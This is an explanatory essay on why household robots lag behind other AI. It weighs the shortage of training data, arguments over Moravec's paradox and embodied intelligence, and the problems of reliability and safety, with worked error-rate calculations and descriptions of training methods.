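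Filming people costs far less. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a small camera on their heads. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on a start-up in the United States that uses gig workers with cameras and has three leading AI laboratories as customers.

An unnamed industry expert estimated that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing the footage for training costs 500 to 700 yuan, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The video also doesn't show how hard the fingers press, and a robot's hand has a different shape from a person's. If a worker sews the same seam all day, each additional hour of footage is less useful for training.

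Goldberg was sceptical of video in general. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including much cooking and laundry, but software can't recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Later results suggest he was too pessimistic, at least about video recorded for the purpose. Researchers at the University of Maryland taught robots four tasks with 30 minutes of human demonstrations each, and UMIACS, the university's computing institute, reports an average success rate of 92.5%. Their method outperformed training on teleoperation data collected in the same time by 41%, perhaps because people do more repetitions with their own hands. Runway's *Praxis-1* describes a model that learned from video first and now controls real robots.

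Training on human video usually still requires some robot data. EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, a project known for its gains from human video, also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further training on robots. Figure's robots learned to walk through cluttered homes from human video alone, but that takes much less precision than opening a jar.

Special tools can narrow the difference between human and robot hands. With the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, a person does the task using a handheld gripper like the one on the robot, so the recorded movements carry over more directly. Gloves that record the wearer's finger movements serve the same purpose for robot hands with several fingers. With either tool, a person can still reach places the robot can't.

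Simulation is by far the fastest source of training data. Figure got "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours" when it trained a robot to walk, according to Understanding AI. Simulations of handling objects are less reliable because friction and tiny changes in the shape of surfaces are hard to measure. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

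Robots already in commercial use could provide the best data. Pertsch told Davison that the cost will fall rapidly once robots earn money while they record. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock but save little of the data, and more recordings of the same weld would add almost nothing. General-purpose household robots can't supply their own first data this way, because nobody would pay for them until they were useful.

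### The largest collections of 2025 and 2026

Data collections have grown enormously since Goldberg wrote, mostly because companies have started to record people instead of robots. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that Generalist, a company that trains models for many kinds of robot, had 270,000 hours of data by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026, when it announced its next model, GEN-1, it had more than half a million hours. Generalist says the pretraining data for both models came from people wearing inexpensive devices and included no robot data. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, then added 7,200 hours from robots in real homes.

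The largest total comes from 觅蜂 (Mifeng), a Chinese data company. It had collected more than a million hours of data by late August 2026 with recording devices that need no robot, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), 凤凰网's repost of 易's article. The retailer JD.com plans to reach 10 million hours within two years, with the help of up to 600,000 people.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Years of non-stop recording | Main source |
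| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open X-Embodiment, shared by 21 institutions | 2023 | 2,000 | 0.2 | Robots, mostly in laboratories |
| Scale AI | 2025 | Over 100,000 | 11 | Teleoperated and autonomous robots |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing devices |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing devices |
| Xiaomi | July 2026 | 100,000 | 11 | People with handheld grippers |
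| 觅蜂 | August 2026 | Over 1,000,000 | 114 | People with recording devices |
| JD.com (planned) | 2028 | 10,000,000 | 1,140 | Video of people |

Goldberg might not accept most of these totals, because in his editorial he asks for video combined with robot motion commands. By this stricter standard, the total has grown from about one year to more than ten.

The data view also predicts that robots will improve steadily as the collections grow, and there is now decent evidence for this. Generalist found that the error of its models follows a scaling law,

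L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error in predicting the next movement on a task after fine-tuning, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The size of α makes an enormous difference. If it is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. If it is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes more chores, but in blind tests on real robots, Generalist found that success rates rose with more pretraining data too.

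On three tasks (servicing a robot vacuum, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-0 succeeded 19% of the time on average without pretraining and 64% with it. GEN-1 reached 99% with about an hour of robot data per task. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for the data view, because the later gain also involved better algorithms, more computation and reinforcement learning. All three tasks are repetitive jobs at a workbench, and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

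Other results suggest the same thing. 易 reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video, and that average progress on 72 tasks, which presumably includes partial credit, rose from 50% to 70%. In August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 attempted new tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that the company compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

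In the GEN-0 announcement, Generalist said robotics was "no longer limited by data", when it had 31 years of recordings, about 0.03% of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Judging by GEN-1, simple workbench tasks seem to need closer to tens of years of data than 100,000. Homes are much more varied, though, and Generalist concluded from its own experiments that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the volume, so even a million hours of sewing recordings would prepare a robot poorly for kitchen work.

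### How long the gap would take to close

Goldberg's editorial suggests that collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at 2025 rates, but those rates can change. A company with 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record 160,000 hours a day, or about 6,700 years of experience a year, and would reach 100,000 years of experience in 15 years. If people controlled all the robots remotely, the company would need at least 20,000 operators on eight-hour shifts.

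Human video is already arriving quickly. In August 2026, Figure's *Introducing Index* reported that people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second to the company's app. At that rate, the app would receive 1,800 years of video a year and reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. Figure discards some of the footage as faulty, fraudulent or repetitive, so collecting that much usable video would take longer. At Generalist's rate of 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years would take almost 1,700 years.

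A hundred thousand years of human video is 876 million hours. Collecting that much would cost roughly $75 billion to $100 billion at the Chinese expert's 600 to 800 yuan an hour for filming and preparation, or $876 billion at Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour. A few very large companies could therefore pay to close the gap if human video is good enough, but probably not if robots need mostly robot data.

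### Whether to build first or collect first

People who agree that robots lack data disagree about how to get it. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually outperform hand-designed methods. Until then, he would use what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to get robots working, so they can collect data on the job.

This kind of engineering divides a task into modules. One might locate a package, another calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper to it, and another plan a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test, repair and replace each module separately, and the underlying geometry and physics make its behaviour predictable. Combined with learned networks, the modules can make a robot reliable enough to sell for one narrow job. Its makers then use the data it records at work to improve it and teach it a related job. This is how Ambi went from sorting packages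 to stacking them. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help when this happens.

Vedder would go straight to large-scale training, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulations based on real scenes. On this view, building modules by hand delays progress, just as language researchers spent years on clever designs that larger models made unnecessary. *It Can Think* describes its author's shift from planning and modular methods to large-scale training after cheap equipment made large datasets practical. The author expects human demonstrations to run out eventually, after which robots will have to learn from their own attempts.

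The other Science Robotics paper of August 2025, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), records a debate on the question at a conference in Atlanta. Daniela Rus of MIT argued alongside Tedrake that physical models work well in controlled settings but can't capture a job like folding laundry. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, replied that without such models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", according to MIT CSAIL. Aude Billard of EPFL, in Switzerland, said robotics differs from language because real data are scarce and a task can vary endlessly, so more data without structure may produce brittle robots. Companies are now working on the scarcity, but they have no obvious answer to the endless variation beyond hoping that a large enough sample of homes covers most of what matters.

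Since the debate, the collect-first approach has gathered varied data much faster. Ambi took four years to gather its 22 years of data, which came from handling packages, while Generalist's 57 years of data cover homes, workshops and warehouses. But data from robots at work includes their failures, such as a grip that slips, which recordings of skilled people largely omit. Both sides have money at stake, since Goldberg co-founded Ambi and the data companies sell data.

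For household robots, the weak point in Goldberg's proposal is the progression from handling packages to working in kitchens. Each step would have to be a job that somebody will pay for, and many household chores have no simple commercial version. Laundry has one, and DYNA's robots already fold towels for paying customers, apparently relying mainly on a learned model. This suggests that robots can start earning money and collecting data early with less conventional engineering than Goldberg has in mind.

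### How much computation robot models use

If data are the main constraint, robot companies should be using much less computation than they could afford, because a bigger training run helps little without more data. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically used about 1% of the training computation of the most advanced models in other fields. It concluded that computation didn't seem to be holding them back.

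Epoch AI estimates that training Figure's first Helix took 8.8 × 10²² operations, and training NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, from June 2025, took 5.8 × 10²³. xAI's Grok 4, a language model released a month later, took 5 × 10²⁶, almost 900 times as much as the NVIDIA model. Lack of data may be one reason for this gap, but robot companies also had smaller budgets, and a model that has to react while a plate is slipping can't be too large.

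Generalist's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through all 270,000 hours of the GEN-0 data would take less than five days. Computing power therefore did not limit training on that collection. At the same speed, though, one pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take 40 years, so a company that closed the data gap would need far more computing power to use the data.

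Epoch AI's manipulation data end in June 2025, and the 1% figure is probably out of date. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both first-person human video and teleoperation recordings, and it can control robots on basic tasks without further training. If models like this count as robot models, the largest robot models now use as much computation as any other AI.

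Robots may also need larger models before more data can help. Generalist found that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as it gave them more recordings, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. Researchers had seen language models stop improving in this way only at around 10 million parameters. Generalist links the difference to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical common sense may take more computation to learn than abstract reasoning.

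## The view that physical skill is a different kind of intelligence

Generalist's suggestion about physical common sense is a mild form of an older idea. In its stronger form, a system that can prove theorems and write software may still lack whatever it takes to wash a pan, and larger collections of recordings won't supply it. People who call physical skill "a different kind of intelligence" can mean at least three things:

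- Different principles: physical skill needs a way of learning that today's neural networks don't have.
- Different senses and data: today's learning methods are good enough, but they need signals, such as touch and force, that text and ordinary video don't contain.
- Harsher demands: physical skill uses the same principles as other skills, but a robot has to act in real time, control contact forces and avoid mistakes that it can't undo.

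A robot company would have to respond differently to each version of this view. If physical skill needs different principles, collecting a million hours of video may waste money. If it needs different senses and data, the company should buy fewer head cameras and more gloves that measure force. If physical skill only makes harsher demands, the company can expect slow but fairly steady progress with its existing methods.

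### Moravec's argument

Around 1978, the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a robot see. Moravec (1998) recalls that the computer took seconds just to go through the million points in each camera picture and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. By contrast, according to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), reasoning programs in the early 1970s did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

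Moravec described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. His explanation of what people now call Moravec's paradox has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution refined perception and movement for about a billion years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000.
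2. The longer evolution has refined a skill, the better the brain performs it, and the harder it is for engineers to match.
3. Perception and movement are therefore harder to build than reasoning, although they feel easier.

This argument doesn't require physical skill to work on different principles from reasoning, and Moravec measured the gap between computers and people in computing power. He compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching a retina would take a billion calculations a second and matching a whole brain ten trillion. He judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. These are differences of degree, and he expected hardware to close the gap in perception and movement within fifty years.

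Household robots still can't cook dinner, and a shortage of raw computing power can't be the whole explanation. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a single H100, a common AI chip. That is at least ten times what Moravec thought necessary. At this rate, a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. Training NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 took a number of operations within this range, yet robots running such models are much clumsier than a ten-year-old.

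### Whether older skills are harder to build

Moravec's first premise is clearly true of sensing and moving in general, but less clearly true of household chores. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) makes a similar evolutionary argument and dates fish to about 550 million years ago, primates to about 120 million and people in roughly their present form to about 2.5 million. Grasping hands are therefore much less than a billion years old, and buttons, keys and frying pans are too recent for people to have evolved much to handle them. Washing a pan, like doing algebra, relies on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

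The second premise also puts physical skills in the wrong order. Moving around has been easier to build than handling objects, but the premise implies the reverse, because animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands. Walking on two legs is a recent skill, but robots also walk well on four.

Vision is a bigger problem for the argument. It is ancient, and researchers used to cite it as a prime example of the paradox. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that they stopped after deep learning greatly improved object recognition in 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers were not yet in the practice of training networks on graphics chips. Speech recognition improved in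 much the same way, and hearing is also ancient, although speech is not.

Recognising a glass is only a small part of seeing it. A network can label the glass correctly without locating its rim to the nearest millimetre, and a robot needs to know where the rim is. Even so, the progress in vision shows that when a skill evolved is a poor guide to how long it will take to reproduce with data and computation.

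Erdil tries to repair the second premise by adding that the skill must also have been under strong selection. Age alone can't be enough, he says, because basic communication is very old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, whereas better movement helps it whatever the others do. He also explains well why the result feels paradoxical. People judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers differ from everyone else. Strong selection has left little variation in basic movement, so picking up a cup looks easy, while mathematical ability varies a great deal and mathematics looks hard.

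From this, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The prediction has held up well, but it is weak evidence for the evolutionary part of his account, because he also expected AI to automate tasks with abundant training data first, and there is plenty of data for software but hardly any for plumbing. The repair also doesn't explain AI's progress in vision, since seeing is both old and valuable. Erdil could answer that networks can train on far more pictures than anyone sees in a lifetime, but then data would be most of the explanation.

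Erdil's article also corrects Moravec's claim that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte, so it can specify at most a tiny fraction of the connections. It can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and a way of learning.

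If so, a child's advantage over a robot may be largely a better learning algorithm, which would be evidence for different principles. This would fit LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has been awake for only 16,000 hours. Erdil agrees that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, but he thinks it works in fundamentally the same way as an artificial neural network.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

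Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, linked the pattern to awareness, writing in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A person doing long division can report every step for a programmer to copy, but nobody can report how they tighten their grip when a wet plate starts to slip.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe how the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had taken over routine office work but not jobs such as cleaning.

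Minsky and Polanyi explain why engineers couldn't program a household robot by hand. They don't explain why a robot would fail to learn from examples, since a neural network doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Neural networks now recognise faces, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions in ways no programmer could have written down.

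Tacit knowledge causes a problem for robots indirectly, because people don't write down what they can't explain. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan. Everyone already knows how to do it, and nobody could explain it anyway. The web therefore has very little about how to move in a kitchen, though it has a great deal about what to do there. This is a reason to think robots need different senses and data, but it leaves open whether they also need different principles.

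### Whether there is a paradox at all

Narayanan doubts that there is any general pattern to explain. Nobody has tested the paradox, he says, and a fair test would be hard to design. A researcher would have to take a sample of tasks, rate how difficult each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The answer would depend on the sample, because it is easy to find tasks of all four kinds:

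| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | Measuring the brightness of an image; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and computers, and nobody remarks on it. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both. The remaining tasks, such as football and web search, are easy for one and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at these will see a strong negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for computers. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes which tasks AI researchers find interesting but can't predict which tasks will turn out to be hard.

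Narayanan also rejects the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks but worked only in narrow domains with complete rules. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for computers. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

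Part of this view is now outdated. In January 2026 Narayanan described reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research as "still very much unsolved", and AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures. But he also suggested that AI reasons best where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, which a proof checker provides in mathematics. A robot cooking dinner, by contrast, may have to wait half an hour to find out that the rice is undercooked, and it can't easily tell which of its actions caused the problem.

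Narayanan's argument from the choice of tasks is convincing as a criticism of a general law. It has little bearing on household robots, though, because adding games such as noughts and crosses to the chart would not make it easier for them to load a dishwasher. A reader of AI as Normal Technology replied similarly that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, only to record the irony that chess is trivial for a simple computer and filling a dishwasher is not. Another reader objected that Narayanan uses "hard" for different things, since football takes most people years to learn, while searching the web is easy but tedious.

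A third reader thought that the paradox disappears once one counts information. A chess position fits into 32 bytes (64 squares at half a byte each), while exabytes wouldn't be enough for a full physical description of a flower. This is a good reason to expect the physical world to be harder than chess. But a robot doesn't need a full description of a flower to put it in a vase, and neural networks learned to recognise flowers in photographs, which also contain far more information than a chess position.

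*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post that predates Narayanan's essay, makes the same criticism and concludes that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers have little or no correlation. A commenter there offers an explanation that doesn't rely on evolution. In any one field, the range from what people find easy to what they find very hard is narrow compared with the range of possible difficulty. With symbols, for instance, it might run from handling 3 items to handling 30. A computer's ability will usually be far above or far below that range, so most tasks look either trivial or impossible for it.

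If this account is right, machines should usually go quickly from hopeless to superhuman. Game-playing programs have done so, but robots have been slower. Laundry robots, for instance, have been improving within the range of human ability for some time, which looks more like ordinary engineering progress than crossing a threshold.

Narayanan argues that if the paradox can't predict anything, it is no reason to expect slow progress, and robotics could have a breakthrough like the one in vision at any time. He adds that new technology usually takes many years to spread even after a breakthrough, which leaves time to prepare.

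### Brooks on intelligence and the body

Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew a more radical conclusion from evolution than Moravec did. He argued that if reasoning appeared so soon after good movement and perception, it must be fairly simple to add to them, and that AI researchers had been wrong to start with reasoning. Moravec (1980) had made a related case in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* for working on mobile robots, noting that almost all the natural systems with the abilities AI researchers wanted were large, mobile animals.

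Most AI researchers of the time assumed that intelligence works on symbols. A perception system would supply a description of the scene, such as "the bananas are above the box", and a central program would reason about it. Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system should get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action. Such a system would have little need for a detailed internal description of the world, because "the world is its own best model". As a model, the world is always complete and up to date, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

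In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks describes how to build a robot from many simple units that run in parallel. Each unit connects perception directly to action, and no central unit manages them. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he calls such robots "situated", because they respond directly to their surroundings, and "embodied", because they do so through a body.

Herbert, one of the MIT robots, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans from people's desks. Brooks explains how it managed this although the units never sent each other messages:

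1. A laser system found an object shaped like a can and steered the robot until its arm was lined up with it.
2. The units controlling the arm monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, they started to move the arm.
3. Simple sensors on the hand guided the fingers to either side of the can.
4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. The arm pulled back as soon as the hand had gripped something.

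If a person put a can directly into Herbert's hand, the robot took it, because nothing in its program depended on the earlier steps. Household robots need this flexibility, and the breakfast robot at the Beijing conference showed something similar.

Herbert is impressive for a robot with slow 8-bit processors, but the claim that a robot can do without a detailed inner model seems too strong for a kitchen. A cook has to remember whether the water has been salted, because dissolved salt is invisible. The University at Buffalo teaching notes *Brooks* raise the general objection that memory, reasoning and learning from advice all need concepts, and therefore representations. The study by Zeng and colleagues partly supports both sides, because the best policies combined frequent new images, as Brooks would recommend, with a record of the past.

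Brooks also listed practical problems that his approach still had to solve, including how to make more than about a dozen units work together and how to build them automatically. Herbert's arm alone used 15 units. A robot that cooks and cleans might need thousands, and engineers would have had to design each one. Training a robot on demonstrations avoids this work, which is a large part of why companies now prefer it.

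In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni disputed the wider claim that intelligence needs a body. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that programs could instead learn to act in operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheap. He has turned out to be largely right, since the most capable AI systems developed from text and software, without bodies. Intelligence in general therefore doesn't seem to need a body, but this doesn't show that text and software are enough for physical skill. Brooks's later work concentrates on that narrower question.

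### What touch lacks

Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, is mainly an attack on the plan to train humanoids from video. The companies' reasoning, as he describes it, is that neural networks learned speech, images and language from large amounts of data with little human design, so they can learn dexterity in the same way. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had already put the data into a form that made learning possible:

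- Speech: engineers typically boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the signal into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of each band of frequencies. Many of these methods come from telephone companies, which had to find out how much of a voice they could discard without making it unintelligible.
- Images: software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay together. A convolutional network then applies the same detectors everywhere, so it can recognise a cat in any part of the picture. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of this design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
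- Language: a program splits text into pieces from a list of about 50,000 and turns each piece into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) that reflects how the piece is used.

All three build on technologies for sending speech, pictures or writing to people in other places and at other times, but people have never had a good way to record what a hand feels and play it back to somebody else. Brooks therefore thinks companies are training on the wrong data. In support, he cites experiments on how people use touch.

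Brooks also thinks that developers are training robots to do the wrong thing. A typical policy turns the current sensor readings directly into an action. He suggests that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot may need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. This is closer to the view that physical skill works on different principles, but he offers it tentatively and with much less evidence than his first claim. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 already writes out a subtask before it moves, which is a simple form of planning, but it doesn't use touch to revise the plan.

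The preprocessing argument is weaker than it first appears. Turning an image into a grid of pixels involves far less preparation than the hand-designed edge and shape detectors that deep learning replaced. A language program, as Brooks himself says, learns most of the pieces and their numbers from text. Some later networks also need less built-in structure. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and learn most of the spatial relationships from data, and wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020, takes in the raw sound wave. Vision transformers generally need more training images to match convolutional networks, which suggests that well-chosen preprocessing mainly reduces the amount of data a network needs. That would still matter a lot in robotics, where data are expensive.

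The part about recording is much stronger, because no network can learn from a signal that nobody captured. One of Brooks's readers countered that language models mastered language from text alone, although sceptics had said this would require experience of the things that words refer to. By the same reasoning, enough video might teach robots to use their hands. Brooks had already conceded in the essay that the success of language models surprised him.

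Video is a less complete source of training data for robots than text is for language models. A language model produces text, so the text it learns from contains examples of the kind of output it has to produce. A robot has to produce movements and forces, but video shows movements only roughly and doesn't show forces.

Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, instead of human-like touch. Brooks replied that he didn't object to this and was criticising the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. So the essay is mostly about different senses and data, and is compatible with a robot learning dexterity by fairly standard methods once it has the right signals. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the humanoid makers he criticises also have a commercial interest in it.

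### The case for a difference of degree

Physical Intelligence accepts that physical skills are unusually hard for machines but denies that they need a new kind of learning. It attributes Moravec's paradox to sparse data and argues that networks can learn what people can't program, as long as the data exist.

Physical Intelligence tested this on a list of challenges that Brooks had used to show how far robots were from human dexterity. The list, a "Robot Olympics" proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, has 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do. Three months after Brooks's essay, the company fine-tuned its π0.6 model on some of them, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Its robots went through a self-closing door, turned a key in a lock and washed a greasy pan. They couldn't hang up a shirt with an inside-out sleeve, because the gripper was too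 wide for the sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules didn't allow.

The average success rate was 52%. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining. That model never completed a task, and its average score with partial credit was 9%, compared with 72% for π0.6. This is good evidence that earlier physical experience made the difference. However, the company ran the trials itself, and a robot that fails about half the time is far from reliable. Each task also required hours of demonstrations, while most eight-year-olds can learn to use a key in a few minutes. Children may therefore still learn by better principles, even if robots can learn the same skills more slowly.

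Harsher demands probably account for some of the remaining difficulty, especially in cooking. Driving shares two of the three, since a driverless car also has to react in real time and can make mistakes it can't undo. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and that self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers. Those two demands were therefore manageable with enough time, at least for a single task. The third, controlling contact forces, hardly arises in driving, because the aim is to avoid touching things.

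### Telling the three meanings apart

All three could be partly true, but they predict different results in experiments that researchers could run:

| Meaning | Experiment | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different principles | Give a robot all the useful senses, then keep adding varied data and enlarging the network | Success in unfamiliar homes levels off well below a person's |
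| Different senses and data | Train the same network for the same number of hours with and without touch and force readings | The version with touch does much better at the same chores |
| Harsher demands | Let a failing policy pause, retry and use unbreakable objects, one change at a time | Success rises to nearly a person's level with no further training |

The first experiment is the hardest to interpret. If success levels off, the network may be too small, as Generalist found with its models of 1 billion parameters. If success keeps rising but a robot needs a thousand times as much practice as a child, different principles aren't necessary, though they could still save a lot of money. Tests of language models that control robots can also help evaluate this view, since such models should be of little use if physical skill has its own principles.

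Teleoperation is a cheaper test, and companies already run it every day. A human operator supplies the intelligence and works through the robot's cameras and hands. NEO managed several chores this way, so its hands and sensors were good enough for an operator to do them. But the operator had spent a lifetime handling household objects with a sense of touch, so the test doesn't show that a network could learn the same skills from video. When an operator also fails at a chore, the fault is more likely to lie in the robot's hands, sensors or the rest of its body, so a better policy may not help much.

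## The view that bodies, reliability and safety set the pace

A robot that does a chore with an operator at the controls, or succeeds unaided half the time, is still far from ready to be left alone in a kitchen. Some roboticists expect making it that dependable to take longer than building a capable model. They argue that better models alone won't put robots in homes, because companies also have to make failures rare, build hands and motors that last for years, and keep the robot from hurting anyone when it does fail.

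Brooks comes close to this view, but Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence reject it. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back.

### How small error rates add up

If a robot gets each of a chore's n steps right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ. It would complete a 30-step chore about 74% of the time with 99% reliability per step, and about 97% of the time with 99.9%.

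Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of whole chores in unfamiliar homes. At that success rate, a robot doing 20 chores a day would fail about nine times a day. At 99%, it would fail about once every five days, which many owners might accept if the failures were harmless.

The improvement from 56% to 99% is larger than it looks. If each chore has 30 steps, a robot that finishes 56% of its chores gets about 98.1% of the steps right. To finish 99% of its chores, it has to get 99.97% of the steps right, which means making errors nearly 60 times less often.

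Confirming such a rate also takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a failure rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If the chore lasts ten minutes, those 3,000 trials take 500 hours, and engineers have to repeat them after a significant change to the policy.

Recovery changes the sum a great deal. If the robot makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, it finishes the chore with probability

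(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

A robot that makes an error on 5% of steps and cannot recover finishes a 30-step task only 21% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 86% of the time, even though its error rate is the same. This is why a robot that often drops socks can still tidy a bedroom by picking them up again.

Retrying only helps, though, if the robot detects its error and a second attempt has a fair chance of working. If attempts were independent, a robot that picks up a sock on 80% of attempts would succeed within three attempts 99% of the time, but they often aren't independent. A policy that misjudges the position of a clear glass's rim may make the same mistake on all three attempts.

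### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A robot's mistake can cause physical harm before anyone can reject it, whereas a user can delete a chatbot's bad answer and ask again, with nothing else changed. If a robot tips a pan of hot oil, for example, the oil may land on the floor or on somebody's arm.

AI systems that prove theorems benefit from being able to discard their mistakes. A program that finds a correct proof in only 5% of attempts will find at least one in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time, and a proof checker can reject the rest. A robot that carries hot oil safely in 95% of attempts succeeds far more often than the program, but it would spill the oil about once every three weeks if it carried it once a day.

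The contrast is only partial, because a software agent can delete files or send money to the wrong person, and a robot could rehearse a movement in simulation before trying it. But simulations reproduce friction poorly, so the error that spills the oil may not appear in the rehearsal.

### Learning from failed attempts

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 is the best-documented attempt to make household skills more reliable. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the model with RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

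After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Leaving out some scaling, the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = V(later) − V(now) − N

where V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. If a robot has 100 steps to go and, ten steps later, has only 80, A is +10. If it drops the cup and now has 120 to go, A is −30.

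The engineers label each recorded action "positive" if its advantage (how much better it went than expected) is above a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The engineers train the policy on both kinds of action. When the robot works, its input includes the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them.

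The final model's success rate was more than 90% for making espresso and for folding T-shirts and shorts, and about 90% for the main stages of assembling boxes. It did less well on varied laundry, which the company tested with button-up shirts. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

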